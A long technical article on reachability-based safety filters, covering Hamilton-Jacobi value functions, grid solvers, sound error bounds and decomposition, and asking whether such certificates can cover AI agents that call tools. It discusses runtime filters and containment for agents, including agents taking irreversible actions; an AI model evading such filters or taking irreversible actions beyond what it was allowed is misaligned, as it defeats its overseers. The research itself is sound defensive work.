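# Certified reachability and AI agents: why safety proofs stop at small systems, and whether they can be extended

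## What a reachability-based safety filter computes

A safety filter sits between a controller and the machine it steers. It passes each proposed action unless taking it would lose the guarantee that the machine stays safe, in which case it blocks or replaces the action. Reachability analysis is one way to find where that guarantee ends. The analyst starts from the outcomes that the designers declare unacceptable and computes backwards to find every situation in which the machine can no longer be guaranteed to avoid them. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Bansal, Chen and colleagues, 2017) lists uses of the method that include automatic aircraft landing, aerial refuelling and path planning for many vehicles at once.

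The computation produces a certificate, a checkable argument that the filtered system avoids failure under stated assumptions. When engineers can compute it exactly, the certificate covers every situation the system can get into, including those nobody thought to test. But they can do this only for small systems. AI agents, programs that use a language model to pursue a goal by writing text, running code and calling other software, are much larger, and some of their actions cannot be undone. Whether an agent could ever have such a certificate depends on exactly what the filter computes and from which inputs.

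### A car and a wall

A car driving straight at a wall can be described by two numbers, its distance x from the wall and its speed v. Together they are its state, the list of variables that, along with future actions, determines how the system can evolve. The dimension of the state is the number of variables, here two. The action is the car's acceleration, which the controller can set anywhere between full braking at 5 m/s² and speeding up at 2 m/s². The failure set is the set of states that the designers declare unacceptable, here every state with x ≤ 0.

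A car at speed v with braking deceleration b needs v²/(2b) metres to stop, which is 40 metres at 20 m/s and 5 m/s². If the car is 35 metres from a wall at this speed, it cannot avoid a collision, although with the brakes fully on it will not hit the wall for another two and a half seconds. This state belongs to the backward reachable tube, the set of states from which avoiding failure within the time horizon cannot be guaranteed. With a horizon of two seconds, the tube would not include this state, because the crash comes later. Analysts therefore lengthen the horizon until the tube stops growing, which happened at five seconds for the small race car used as the running example in *Unified Overview of Safety Certificate Functions* (Wang, Cohen and colleagues, 2026).

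A driver outside the tube can always keep the car outside it by braking. The region outside the tube is therefore a controlled invariant set, meaning that some control can keep the system inside the set under any allowed disturbance. It is the largest such set that avoids the wall. Smaller ones are easy to find, such as the set of states in which the car is parked. A filter built on too small a set is conservative, meaning it forbids more than safety requires, and its certificate is vacuous if it forbids everything useful. Hsu, Hu and Fisac (2023) remark in *The Safety Filter* that customers may return a robot that stays safe by never moving.

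### The recursion

To find the largest set, one computes a value function V, which gives for each state the worst safety margin that the best control can still guarantee. Let h(s) be the margin right now, here the distance to the wall, and let f(s,a) be the state that follows one time step after action a. Without disturbances, V satisfies an equation that *Towards General Language-Conditioned Latent Safety Filters* (2026) gives in this form:

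V(s) = min{ h(s), max over a of V(f(s,a)) }

The term V(f(s,a)) is the smallest margin from the next state onwards if the controller does its best from there. The maximum is taken over actions, to make that margin as large as possible. The outer minimum is the smaller of this future margin and the present one, so recovering later does not cancel a failure. Since V appears on both sides, the usual procedure is to start with V = h and apply the right-hand side repeatedly until the values stop changing.

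For the car the best action is full braking, and one can follow the margins by hand:

| Seconds of full braking | Speed (m/s) | Distance left, starting at 50 m | Distance left, starting at 30 m |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 20 | 50 | 30 |
| 1 | 15 | 32.5 | 12.5 |
| 2 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| 3 | 5 | 12.5 | −7.5 |
| 4 | 0 | 10 | −10 |

The smallest entry in each column is the value of the starting state, which is 10 for the car at 50 metres and −10 for the car at 30. A negative distance is how far past the wall's position the car would have travelled if the wall had not been there. In general, V = x − v²/(2b). A rule based only on the present distance would count the second car as safe because it is still 30 metres from the wall.

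A reachability-based safety filter answers a yes-or-no question by computing a number, because a number such as a distance gives a solver a slope to follow, unlike a yes-or-no answer. The idea goes back to Rufus Isaacs, who studied pursuit games at the RAND Corporation in the 1950s. As Hsu, Hu and Fisac recount, Isaacs showed that a game about whether the pursuer catches the evader can be recast as one about how close the pursuer gets, and that the best play in the second game is also best in the first.

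### Two players

Slopes and wind also affect the car's motion. Control theorists call any influence the controller does not choose a disturbance, and they assume it stays within a stated bound. Suppose slope and wind together can accelerate the car forward by at most 1 m/s². In the recursion, "max over a of V(f(s,a))" becomes "max over a of min over d of V(f(s,a,d))", where d is the disturbance. The worst disturbance reduces net braking to 4 m/s², so the stopping distance at 20 m/s rises from 40 metres to 50.

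In continuous time the same computation becomes the Hamilton-Jacobi-Isaacs variational inequality, which Paudel and Borquez (2026), in *Estimation-Aware Reachability*, state in full. In the notation used here it reads:

min{ ∂V/∂t + max over a of min over d of ∇V · f(s,a,d), h(s) − V(s,t) } = 0, with V(s,T) = h(s)

Here f is the rate at which the state changes, ∇V collects the slopes of V along each state variable, and T is the end of the horizon. The product ∇V · f is the rate at which the guaranteed margin changes as the system moves. The equation makes both terms in the braces at least zero, and at least one of them exactly zero. Where h − V is zero, the present is the worst moment. Everywhere else the worst moment is still ahead, and V stays constant while both sides play their best. For example, the undisturbed car's V has slope 1 in x and −v/b in v. Under full braking, x changes at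 the rate −v and v at the rate −b, so the products are −v and +v, which cancel.

The two players are the controller, which picks a to make V large, and the disturbance, which picks d to make it small. The disturbance can respond to the controller's current action but cannot foresee later ones. Wind does not actually react to what the controller does, but as Bansal and colleagues explain, one of the possible disturbances will happen to be the worst for any given action, and a guarantee has to cover it. The disturbance can also represent another agent. In their example of two aircraft, it is the other pilot's steering, and the failure set holds the states in which the planes are within five miles of each other horizontally.

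### From a value to a filter

Once V is known, the filter needs only its sign. For each proposed action it computes the worst value that V could take in the next state. If that is positive, the action passes. If it is zero or below, failure can no longer be ruled out, and the filter applies a fallback action, such as braking or halting, which designers assume to keep the system safe whenever the filter intervenes. (Some authors count zero itself as safe. Little hangs on it.)

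The undisturbed car is 65 metres from the wall, moving at 20 m/s, and the controller issues a command to accelerate at 2 m/s² for one second. That would leave the car 44 metres from the wall at 22 m/s, needing 48.4 metres to stop, so V would be −4.4 and the filter brakes instead. If the command had been to hold speed, the car would have ended 45 metres from the wall with V = 5. The filter would have allowed that command, but would reject it if the controller repeated it one second later.

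Hsu and colleagues prove that this works for any filter made of a fallback, a monitor that checks whether the fallback would still succeed after the proposed action, and a rule for intervening when it would not. The proof is by induction. If the fallback can keep the system safe from the starting state, and the filter allows only actions that preserve this ability, then the fallback can keep the system safe from every later state, even if the filter never uses it.

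The proof does not depend on how the controller picks its actions, which is why the scheme is attractive for AI. Baheri and Wei (2026), in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents*, point out that a language model is an opaque controller that its operators replace every few months, so an argument tied to one model is out of date almost immediately. A certificate for the filter would still hold after the model was replaced.

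### What the certificate rests on

The proof is only as good as its inputs, of which there are five:

- A state description. The variables have to suffice for predicting what can happen next, and the filter has to know their values. Paudel and Borquez show how a filter that runs on a noisy estimate can step in too late, when the true state is already inside the tube.
- A model of the dynamics, the function f. If worn brakes deliver 4 m/s² where the model has 5, the car at 45 metres passes the check and hits the wall.
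- A disturbance bound. A gust beyond the bound voids the guarantee, while a very generous bound makes the filter forbid nearly everything.
- A failure set. The car's filter protects nobody who steps into the road, because the failure set mentions only the wall.
- A fallback action that works from wherever the filter may need it.

Hsu and colleagues reject the complaint that people who seek guarantees want "absolute safety". A certificate gives conditions under which a particular system will not suffer a specified class of failures. The inputs contain those conditions.

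Guarantees also differ in strength, even when all five inputs are right. The strongest kind is sound for every state, meaning that the filter never marks an unsafe state as safe, though it may mark some safe states as unsafe. The formula for the car gives this kind of guarantee. A statistical guarantee is a bound that holds, with stated confidence, for most states drawn from a stated distribution. For example, we might have 99.9% confidence that at most one in a thousand states drawn at random from the track is wrongly marked safe. Such a bound is very useful if the system visits states roughly as the sampling did, but less so if something steers it towards the exceptions, as an agent searching for a way around an obstacle might. Guarantees also differ in what the probability refers to. Paudel and Borquez bound the chance of failure at each instant separately and state that they have not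 established a bound for the whole run. Baheri and Wei bound the chance of harm over a whole task, with a confidence that refers to the logs from which they estimated it.

A system that has only been tested has neither kind of guarantee, because tests cover only the cases somebody tried. Hsu and colleagues put filters that rely on a neural network's estimate of V in this category, however well they perform in practice, unless some further argument supports the estimate. Moon and Varshney (2026), in *Containment Verification*, rank guarantees for AI agents in much the same order and put red-teaming, in which testers try to provoke bad behaviour, lowest. Developers' evidence that a model is safe now consists mostly of evaluations, which *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (2024) considers insufficient for safety-critical uses.

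### An agent in place of the car

An AI agent acts by emitting text, which may be a reply to its user, a program to run, an e-mail to a supplier, or a tool call. A tool call is a structured request to other software, such as "delete" followed by a file path, with arguments that the model fills in freely. For the car, the maximum over actions was easy to find because harder braking always helps. Wang and colleagues get a similar shortcut for their race car, which has five state variables, because the signs of two slopes of V determine the best control. Text has no such ordering. An argument of twenty tokens (the word fragments in which language models write) from a vocabulary of 100,000 has 10^100 possible values, and if two of them differ by one character, one may refer to a scratch folder and the other to the customer database.

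The state is even harder to define. Baheri and Wei observe that the natural state of a language-model controller is the whole transcript of prompts, calls and replies so far, which has no fixed size, so they replace it with a short list of yes-or-no facts. What happens next also depends on things outside the transcript, such as the files, servers and people the agent interacts with. Bajcsy and Fisac (2024), in *Human-AI Safety*, define the full state as the state of the world together with the internal states of the AI and the human, and note that in general no single participant can access all of it. In one of their examples, a chatbot helping a child prepare food tells the child to take a bowl, and the child puts a metal one in the microwave. To prevent this, a filter would have had to act when the chatbot gave that instruction, much as the car has to brake at 40 metres.

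Bajcsy and Fisac extend the filter theorem to such systems by using the AI's internal representation as the state. However, the theorem guarantees only that the system avoids states the AI itself would class as possible failures, and it assumes a monitor that correctly predicts from the representation what people may do. For the car, the failure states and the predictions were both easy to obtain.

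Agents can also get into states that are already lost. For example, an agent might schedule a mass mailing for midnight and have no permission to cancel it. No message has gone out yet, but nothing the agent does later can stop the mailing. Baheri and Wei's fallback is to halt and hand over to a human, which they assume is safe from every state in which harm has not yet occurred. If that were true, no state outside the failure set would be lost, and the filter would need to look only one action ahead. The mailing violates this assumption, unless the designers count the scheduling itself as the failure.

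### Three ways the gap could be one of principle

If halting is safe, a filter that permits only halting can always be certified. Baheri and Wei prove this for their setting and call the resulting filter "safe and useless". A fundamental barrier to certification would therefore have to rule out sound certificates that still let the agent do useful work. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* names three components that any such guarantee needs: a model of the world, a specification of safety and a verifier. Any of the three could turn out to be unobtainable.

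Even with a perfect model and an exact failure set, finding V, or a useful approximation that errs only towards caution, might take more work than any computer can do. The standard method solves the equation on a grid of states and in practice works only up to about six variables. A general barrier would have to hold for every method, not just this one. Having a huge number of possible cases doesn't by itself make a proof infeasible either. Moon and Varshney prove a property of an agent's software for every action value the model could emit, without trying them one by one.

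The model may be impossible to know, because the recipient of an e-mail, unlike brakes governed by physics, may do almost anything. A disturbance bound can always be made wide enough to be certainly true. Hsu and colleagues give the extreme case, a model in which the disturbance alone determines the next state. This model fits every possible history, but if the disturbance can lead to failure, no action is safe under it. For an agent among people, the question is whether any bound is both true and narrow enough to permit useful work.

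There may also be no way to test for the failure. The recursion starts from h, which for the car is a distance that a sensor can measure. Bajcsy and Fisac mention a chatbot that produces a racist slight and may have no way to detect the harm to the person reading it. Moon and Varshney leave truthfulness and deception outside their proof because these depend on what the words mean, not on which operation the agent requests. If no procedure can determine whether a given state is a failure, h is undefined, and a faster computer or a better model of the world would not fix that.

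## Why grid methods stop at a few state dimensions

The car's value function is given by the formula V = x − v²/(2b), because full braking is always its best action and motion under braking is easy to work out. For a car that also steers, or an aircraft with another one chasing it, there is usually no such formula, and engineers compute V numerically on a grid. Bansal and colleagues explain that this method can handle nonlinear dynamics, disturbances and unsafe sets of any shape, whereas faster methods restrict at least one of these. However, the computation it requires grows exponentially with the number of state variables, a problem control theorists call the curse of dimensionality.

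### The level-set algorithm

The algorithm takes its name from the boundary of the backward reachable tube, which is the level set V = 0. To run it on the undisturbed car, lay a grid over the state space with nodes one metre apart in distance and 1 m/s apart in speed, up to 20 m/s. At every node, store the failure function h, which is the distance x. This is already the right V for a horizon of zero seconds, since a car with no time left to move has only its present margin. The solver then lengthens the horizon in small steps backward in time. In each step, at every node, it

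1. estimates the slopes of V from the values at neighbouring nodes,
2. finds the action that makes ∇V · f largest, against the disturbance (if there is one) that makes it smallest,
3. adds ∇V · f times the length of the step to the stored value, unless that would raise it.

At the start V = x everywhere, so at the node at 30 metres and 20 m/s the slope is 1 in x and 0 in v, and ∇V · f is −20 whatever the car does. A step of 0.04 seconds lowers the value there from 30 to 29.2. The value at the neighbouring node at 19 m/s falls only to 29.24, so in the second step V has a slope of −0.04 in v, and braking at 5 m/s² changes ∇V · f from −20 to −19.8. The benefit of braking builds up over further steps. The values have nearly settled after about four seconds' worth of steps, the time the car needs to stop.

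*Hardware and Software Acceleration for Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability Analysis* (Bui, 2021) gives pseudocode that follows this pattern, with a smoothing term that keeps the calculation stable. Its rule for the time step gives the 0.04 seconds used here. The car must not cross more than about one cell per step, because the calculation takes slopes only from adjacent nodes. A finer grid therefore needs more time steps as well as more nodes.

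### What the grid costs

With 100 points per variable and 4 bytes per value, one copy of V takes up:

| State variables | Nodes | Memory |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 3 | 10^6 | 4 MB |
| 4 | 10^8 | 400 MB |
| 5 | 10^10 | 40 GB |
| 6 | 10^12 | 4 TB |
| 10 | 10^20 | 400 exabytes |

Each new variable multiplies the memory by 100, so a computer with a thousand times more memory can handle only one and a half more variables. Six variables are too few to describe a drone that can tilt and turn in any direction, which needs twelve: three each for position, velocity, orientation and rate of rotation. Yes-or-no facts need less memory because each one only doubles the number of nodes, but forty of them take 4.4 terabytes, slightly more than six continuous variables.

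Running time also grows exponentially with the number of variables. Halving the spacing between nodes in a system with n variables multiplies the number of nodes by 2^n and doubles the number of time steps, so a four-variable problem takes 32 times as long at twice the resolution.

### Where practice stands

Bui wrote a faster toolbox for these computations and put the practical limit at six variables on a personal computer with 32 GB of memory. Bui's test grids get coarser as variables are added, with 100 points per variable in three dimensions, 60 in four, 40 in five and 25 in six. On a 100-metre stretch of road, 25 points would be about four metres apart, roughly the length of a car. The six-variable problem, an underwater vehicle in a current, still had 244 million nodes and took a day. The MATLAB toolbox that Bui used for comparison could not run it.

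*Enabling Safe and Robust Control of Robots via Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (Li, 2020) computes a usable tube for a six-variable model of a car without building a six-dimensional grid. The model, which is sometimes mentioned as a once intractable problem that can now be solved, has two variables for position and one each for heading, forward speed, sideways speed and turning rate. Li split it into overlapping pieces of at most three variables each, which the structure of the car's dynamics allows. The computation took 17 minutes for a horizon of two seconds, and the resulting tube is somewhat conservative.

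On full grids, the recent progress has been in speed. Weekly and Bayen (2026), in *Online Hamilton–Jacobi Reachability Onboard the Robot Control Loop*, presented a solver for graphics processors (GPUs) that is fast enough to recompute the tube while a robot is moving. They timed it on a single workstation GPU against a widely used solver from Stanford:

| Problem | Grid | Nodes | Weekly and Bayen | Stanford solver |
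| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Pursuit, 3 variables | 51³ | 133,000 | 8.9 ms | 52 ms |
| Pursuit, 3 variables | 101³ | 1.03 million | 102 ms | 804 ms |
| Pursuit, 4 variables | 31⁴ | 0.92 million | 16.4 ms | 150 ms |
| Pursuit, 4 variables | 51⁴ | 6.8 million | 222 ms | 3,885 ms |

A robot that updates its controls 30 times a second has 33 milliseconds per update, so in both problems it could recompute V on the coarser grid each time. Engineers have usually computed V once, over minutes or hours, and had the robot look it up afterwards, but a stored V is out of date as soon as the wind picks up or the road gets wet. Weekly and Bayen have used their solver to dispatch six simulated quadcopters to wildfires, but have not yet tested it as a safety filter. Bui had earlier run a four-variable solver on a special-purpose chip in the cloud and used it to steer a real robot car around obstacles.

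None of this changes the exponent. Weekly and Bayen write that "we only move the constants", and their timings agree with this. Going from 31 to 51 points per variable in four dimensions should take about twelve times as long, counting the extra time steps, and the measured time rose by a factor of 13.5. With six variables at 51 points each, a single copy of V would take 70 GB, and their GPU has 20 GB. Bui's chip ran up to 103 times faster than the MATLAB toolbox, which is about enough to offset the extra computation from adding one variable at 100 points per variable.

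### An ordinary grid solution is not sound

The equation defines V exactly, but a grid solver only approximates it, so solving the equation on a grid does not by itself certify the result. Weekly and Bayen, for instance, nevertheless describe the tubes that the method provides as "certified".

For the car and the wall, we can work out the error by hand. If the solver takes the slope in v from the next lower speed, its values settle at x − (v² + v·Δv)/(2b), where Δv is the grid spacing in speed. At 20 m/s with a spacing of 1 m/s, the computed stopping distance is 42 metres, compared with a true distance of 40. Halving the spacing gives 41. The solution therefore converges as the grid gets finer, and the error is cautious at every resolution because the solver overestimates the stopping distance.

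Whether a grid registers an obstacle smaller than its spacing depends on where the nodes happen to fall. Suppose a post 20 centimetres across stands in a car park, and the solver uses a square grid with nodes half a metre apart. If the post is exactly in the middle of four nodes, each node is 35 centimetres from its centre and 25 from its surface, so the solver stores h = 0.25 at all four. Interpolating between them also gives 0.25 at the centre of the post, where the true value is −0.10, so the failure set is missing from the grid. The backward steps can't restore it, because a simple solver only averages the stored values and takes the larger or smaller of them, which can't produce a negative number from positive ones. A filter that used this V would let the car drive into the post.

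An engineer would notice a missing post and draw it thicker, but a missing sliver of the tube is much harder to notice because it is defined by some combination of speed, heading and turning rate.

Errors of this kind occur in practice. Li tested the splitting method on a four-variable system that was still small enough to compute on the full grid. In theory, splitting can only enlarge the tube, so every state outside the enlarged tube should be safe, but Li reports a few exceptions "due to numerical errors". Weekly and Bayen found that on the four-variable pursuit problem their tube was more than 7% smaller than the Stanford solver's on the same grids. The two programs differ in how they smooth the solution and how they fill in values beyond the edge of the grid. When Weekly and Bayen matched both choices, the tubes agreed to within 0.6%. This agreement is good evidence that neither program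 has a bug, but it doesn't show which original tube was closer to the truth, or whether either contained every unsafe state.

Crandall and Lions proved in 1984 that a class of simple solvers converges, with an error that shrinks at least as fast as the square root of the time step (recounted in Tabbara, Badr and Sibai, 2025, *A Quantitative Approach to Reach-Avoid Reachability Analysis for Discrete-Time Nonlinear Control Systems*). The theorem does not cover the more accurate scheme that Weekly and Bayen use, and existing solvers generally do not account for the error that remains at the resolution used. Engineers can have the filter intervene while V is still slightly positive, but they need a bound on the error to know how large that margin should be.

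### Bounds that hold at any resolution

Tabbara and colleagues compute such a bound by reasoning about whole cells instead of single points, using Lipschitz constants, which limit how fast a function can change. If h has Lipschitz constant L, its values at two states a distance r apart differ by at most L·r. The value of h at the centre of a cell therefore gives a lower and an upper bound on h everywhere in the cell.

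In the car park, each node has a cell around it that extends 0.25 metres in each direction. Tabbara and colleagues measure the distance between two states by the largest difference in any coordinate, which gives the distance to a post a Lipschitz constant of √2. The lower bound on h for each of the four cells around the post is then 0.25 − √2 × 0.25, or about −0.10. Because this bound is negative, all four cells count as possibly unsafe, and the grid no longer misses the post.

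The same reasoning applies to motion. Let the car brake fully for one second from the cell centred on 50 metres and 20 m/s, with a half-width of 0.5 in each variable. The centre moves to 32.5 metres and 15 m/s. The Lipschitz constant of this one-second step is 2, because a difference in speed also becomes a difference in position. So every car that started in the cell ends up between 31.5 and 33.5 metres and between 14 and 16 m/s. This box overlaps six cells, and the algorithm treats all six as possible successors. The lower bound on V assumes that the car always lands in the worst of them:

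V_low(s) = min{ h_low(s), max over a of min over s′ of V_low(s′) }

Here s is a cell, h_low(s) is the lower bound on h within that cell, and s′ ranges over the cell's possible successors under action a. This is the two-player recursion again, with grid error in place of the disturbance. The upper bound V_high uses the upper bound on h and assumes the best successor instead of the worst.

If V_low is positive, every state in the cell is safe. If V_high is zero or below, every state in the cell is lost, provided the controller has only finitely many actions and the algorithm has considered all of them. If neither condition holds, the cell is undecided, and the algorithm cuts it in two along its longest side, recomputes the bounds and repeats. Cells still undecided at the end count as unsafe, so stopping early makes the filter more conservative but never unsound.

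Tabbara and colleagues tried this on a car with three state variables that drives at constant speed and has to reach a target without hitting a round obstacle. On a fixed grid of 120³ cells, computing the bounds took 2.69 seconds on a laptop. The standard toolbox, at about the same resolution, took 8,046 seconds and gave no bound. The ratio of about 3,000 overstates the new method's advantage, because the two programs solve different problems. The toolbox treats time as continuous, while the new algorithm checks the car's state only once every 0.3 seconds, so its guarantee doesn't cover what happens in between. It also allows only three steering commands and includes no disturbance. ROCS 2.0, which also gives sound results in discrete time, is a fairer comparison. It took 18 seconds with cells of similar size and certified a smaller region.

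Sound bounds are practical to compute for a system as small as the car. When the car only had to avoid the obstacle, 973,616 of the 1.73 million cells in the same grid were certainly safe, 464,032 were certainly lost, and the remaining 17% were undecided. Tabbara and colleagues ran a 1,000-step simulation from one random state in each safe cell, and every run kept at least the margin that the bound guaranteed.

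Repeated splitting soon becomes impractical as variables are added. For systems with two, three and four variables, the algorithm decided between 88% and 98% of the state space, in times that rose from about 5 minutes to 32. For a five-variable car model, it had decided 11.5% of the state space after eight rounds of splitting, which took only 64 seconds, but it ran out of memory in the ninth round on a machine with 18 GB.

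Splitting only the undecided cells takes roughly one variable off the exponent, but the number of cells still grows exponentially with dimension. The undecided cells lie mostly along the boundary of the tube, which has one dimension fewer than the state space, so halving their width multiplies their number by about 4 in three dimensions and by 16 in five. The algorithm also stores each cell's possible successors for every action. If the box of successors is three cells wide in each direction, that makes 27 cells per action in three dimensions and 243 in five, and the five-variable car has nine actions. For some classes of systems, exponential growth is provably unavoidable for any general method.

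## Certificates that exploit structure in the system

A general method must handle the hardest systems in its class, but many real systems are much easier. In *Numerical Verification of Affine Systems with up to a Billion Dimensions*, Bak, Tran and Johnson (2018) checked a system with a billion variables, while the algorithm of Tabbara and colleagues ran out of memory on a five-variable model of a car. The billion-variable problem was easier in almost every respect except size. Whether engineers can find a certificate therefore depends on how the variables interact and how much of the safe region the filter has to find, as well as on the number of variables.

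### Splitting a system into parts

Suppose two warehouse robots work in separate halls, each described by two variables for position and one for heading. Together they form a six-variable system, for which V takes up 4 terabytes on a grid with 100 points per variable. But neither robot affects the other, so an engineer can solve two three-variable problems and store both solutions in 8 megabytes. Chen and Tomlin (2015) generalize this saving in *Exact and Efficient Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability for Decoupled Systems*. With k points per variable, the number of grid points falls from k^n to the sum of k^(n_i), where n_i is the number of variables in part i. A system of a hundred robots in separate halls would have 300 variables but need only 400 megabytes.

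If a crash in either hall counts as failure, the value for the pair is the smaller of the two robots' values. This is exact because each robot can follow its own best plan whatever the other does.

Other failures require two things to happen at once. Two drones collide only if they overlap horizontally and vertically at the same moment. Computing a tube for each direction and treating every state that lies in both tubes as lost is conservative, since the two overlaps may happen at different times. Chen and Tomlin avoid this by combining the parts separately for each moment and then collecting the results over the whole horizon, which they state recovers V exactly. Chen, Herbert and colleagues (2016), in *Decomposition of Reachable Sets and Tubes for a Class of Nonlinear Systems*, state the same for a wider class of systems, provided that for every moment in the horizon some state is bound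 to be in failure at that moment.

However, the procedure can miss unsafe states, because the best action for avoiding failure at one moment may cause it at another. For example, the car could be moving at 20 m/s, 35 metres from a barrier one metre thick. Under full acceleration it would be inside the barrier between 1.62 and 1.66 seconds from now, and under full braking it would reach the barrier after 2.59 seconds. At every moment, at least one of these commands would have the car outside the barrier, so the calculation marks the state as safe, even though every command leads to a crash. The extra condition doesn't help, because a very thick wall a kilometre further on would satisfy it without changing anything for the car.

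### When the parts share variables or controls

Few systems split as cleanly as the robots. Chen and colleagues allow parts to share variables as long as each part is self-contained, meaning its own variables and controls are enough to predict it. *Reach Set Approximation through Decomposition with Low-dimensional Sets and High-dimensional Matrices* (2018) calls this "a strong assumption", but many models of vehicles satisfy it. For example, a car moving at constant speed has two position variables and a heading. The heading determines how fast each position variable changes, and neither position variable affects the other, so each forms a self-contained part with the heading. With 251 points per variable, Chen and colleagues needed about 80 minutes to solve the three-variable problem directly and 30 seconds to solve it in two parts. The results for failure half a second ahead were indistinguishable.

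*Scalable Learning of Safety Guarantees for Autonomous Systems using Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2021) also splits a ten-variable model of a hovering drone into parts of four, four and two variables. This reduces the grid from 9.76 × 10^16 points to 5.76 million for the four-variable parts and 10,000 for the two-variable part. One four-variable part still took 1.6 hours to solve. Starting the solver from an existing approximate solution cut this to 144 seconds.

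It is more dangerous for parts of a system to share a control than to share a variable. Suppose a car is 45 metres from a wall and travelling at 20 m/s, and a truck with no brakes is following 5 metres behind at the same speed. The distance to the wall and the car's speed form one self-contained part, and the gap to the truck and the car's speed form another. In the first part, full braking stops the car 5 metres short of the wall. In the second, holding speed keeps the truck 5 metres away. Both parts have a value of 5, so the combined value is 5 and the filter classifies the car as safe. But the car can't brake and hold its speed at once, so it will crash within two and a half seconds.

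Control theorists call states where the combined value is wrong "leaking corners". In safety problems, they occur when a failure in either part counts as a failure of the whole system and the parts need conflicting values of the same control input. The combined value can then label an unsafe state safe. A shared disturbance causes the opposite error. The analysis assumes the worst disturbance for each part separately, although the two may be unable to occur at the same time, so the result is conservative.

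*Threshold Strategy for Leaking Corner-Free Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability with Decomposed Computations* (He, Mariappan and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to repair the error. Where one part has a much lower value than the other, the controller can concentrate on the part in danger, because the other has margin to spare. The conflict arises where the values are close. The algorithm therefore flags every node where they differ by less than a threshold and recomputes V there with the ordinary grid update. Whenever a value changes, the algorithm also updates the neighbouring nodes, and it continues until no value changes.

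In a two-variable test, 1,344 of 10,201 nodes were wrong after ten time steps. The threshold flagged only 1,001 nodes, but the spreading updates corrected the rest. In a six-variable model of a drone, 3.89 million of 85.8 million nodes were wrong after a single step of 0.02 seconds, and the repair fixed all of them. Computing V over a horizon of 0.1 seconds took 263 seconds, including 251 for the repair. The repair also requires the full grid, which the split was meant to avoid. For ten variables with the same 21 points each, storing one copy of V would take 67 terabytes.

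### Treating the missing variables as disturbance

When a system does not split, an engineer can drop some of its variables from the state and treat them as disturbances that can take any value within a known range at any moment. In *Overapproximating Reachable Sets by Hamilton-Jacobi Projections*, Mitchell and Tomlin (2002) applied this to a pursuit between two aircraft, which has two variables for relative position and one for relative heading. They dropped the heading, so the evader had to keep away from the pursuer as if it might be pointing in the worst direction. The computation took less than a minute, compared with about 20 minutes for the full problem. The computed unsafe region was considerably larger than the true one, but it was the smallest possible without using the heading.

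The outcome depends heavily on which variables the engineer drops. In the example of the car and the wall, suppose we drop the speed and know only that it lies between 0 and 20 m/s. The worst-case disturbance is then a constant 20 m/s, and braking has no effect because speed is no longer in the model. Every state within 40 metres of the wall counts as lost over a horizon of two seconds. If the horizon is long enough, every state counts as lost, even for a parked car, so the analysis can't certify any state as safe.

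Mitchell and Tomlin only conjectured that their method was sound, because the theorems they relied on assumed fixed ranges, while the range they allowed for a missing variable could change with time and with the remaining variables. In *Fast Reachable Set Approximations via State Decoupling Disturbances*, Chen, Herbert and Tomlin (2016) proved a version with fixed ranges for a vehicle that has to reach a goal. If a plan works for every value the missing variable might take, it also works for the values it actually takes. The same reasoning applies to avoiding failure. To make the results less conservative, they divided the range into as many as 32 slices and solved each one separately. A narrow slice gives the missing variable less freedom, but its solution only covers trajectories on which the variable stays inside the slice.

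For linear systems, a better option is often to change coordinates first, so that the parts can be analysed separately with only a little conservatism. Bansal and colleagues describe methods that do this.

### A formula for one state at a time

A filter needs V only at the states that the system might enter next. Darbon and Osher (2016), in *Algorithms for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for Certain Hamilton-Jacobi Equations*, compute V at a single state x, without a grid, from a classical formula due to Hopf:

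V(x,t) = max over p of { x · p − J\*(p) − t H(p) }

Here t is the length of the horizon and J is the starting function, which like h is negative inside the failure set and positive outside. The vector p is a candidate slope of V, with one entry per state variable. H(p) is the fastest rate at which the system's motion can lower V if the slope is p, and J\*(p) is the maximum of p · y − J(y) over all states y. An optimiser searches over the n entries of p instead of computing a value at each of k^n nodes.

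One of Darbon and Osher's examples can be solved by hand. The failure set is a ball of radius 1 metre, with J(x) = (r² − 1)/2, where r is the distance from its centre. A disturbance can push an object in any direction at up to 1 m/s, and there is no control, so H(p) is the length of p. By symmetry, the best p points away from the centre. Only its length is left to choose, and the formula gives V = ((r − t)² − 1)/2 for r > t. This is positive exactly when r is greater than 1 + t, so after three seconds every state within 4 metres of the centre is unsafe. The calculation is the same in any number of dimensions.

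Darbon and Osher report times between 10^-4 and 10^-8 seconds per evaluation on a laptop. Because the formula takes a maximum over p, any single p gives a lower bound on V. An optimiser that stops too early therefore makes the filter more conservative rather than less safe.

The conditions are restrictive, though. The velocity must depend only on the control and the disturbance, not on the current state. J also has to be convex, so the failure set can't have dents or consist of separate pieces. Darbon and Osher handle some non-convex cases by combining several solutions. They also extend the formula to linear dynamics by a change of variables, which covers a car braking on a straight road but not a car that steers, because multiplying its speed by the cosine of its heading makes the dynamics nonlinear. *Algorithm for Overcoming the Curse of Dimensionality for State-dependent Hamilton-Jacobi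 equations* (2017) takes up this harder case.

Finally, the formula gives the value for failure exactly at the end of the horizon, which can differ from the value for failure at any time before then. In the example the two are the same, since the disturbance can stop pushing once the object is inside the ball.

### How to check a billion variables

Bak and colleagues asked whether any state in a given initial set can lead to failure within a time limit, in a system that nobody controls. This is a simpler question than the one a filter has to answer. Their systems are affine, which means that each variable changes at a rate equal to a weighted sum of the variables plus a constant. Adding a variable that always equals 1 removes the need for a separate constant. The state at time t is then the initial state multiplied by the matrix e^(At), where A contains the weights.

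If linear inequalities describe both the initial states and the failure set, checking one moment in time is a linear program, a kind of optimisation problem that standard software solves efficiently. The obstacle is the size of the matrix, which for a million variables has 10^12 entries and takes up 8 terabytes.

Most of those entries are usually irrelevant. For example, a block of metal divided into 1,000 cells along each edge has a billion temperatures. If failure means that one particular cell overheats, only one row of the matrix matters, the row that gives the influence of each initial temperature on that cell. Bak and colleagues compute this row with a single simulation, using the transpose of A. If o directions define the failure set and the initial states vary in i directions, their method stores only o × i numbers per time step and needs only as many simulations as the smaller of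 o and i. The simulations are fast when A is sparse, as it is for heat, because each cell exchanges heat only with its neighbours. Their largest example was a heat diffusion problem with a billion variables.

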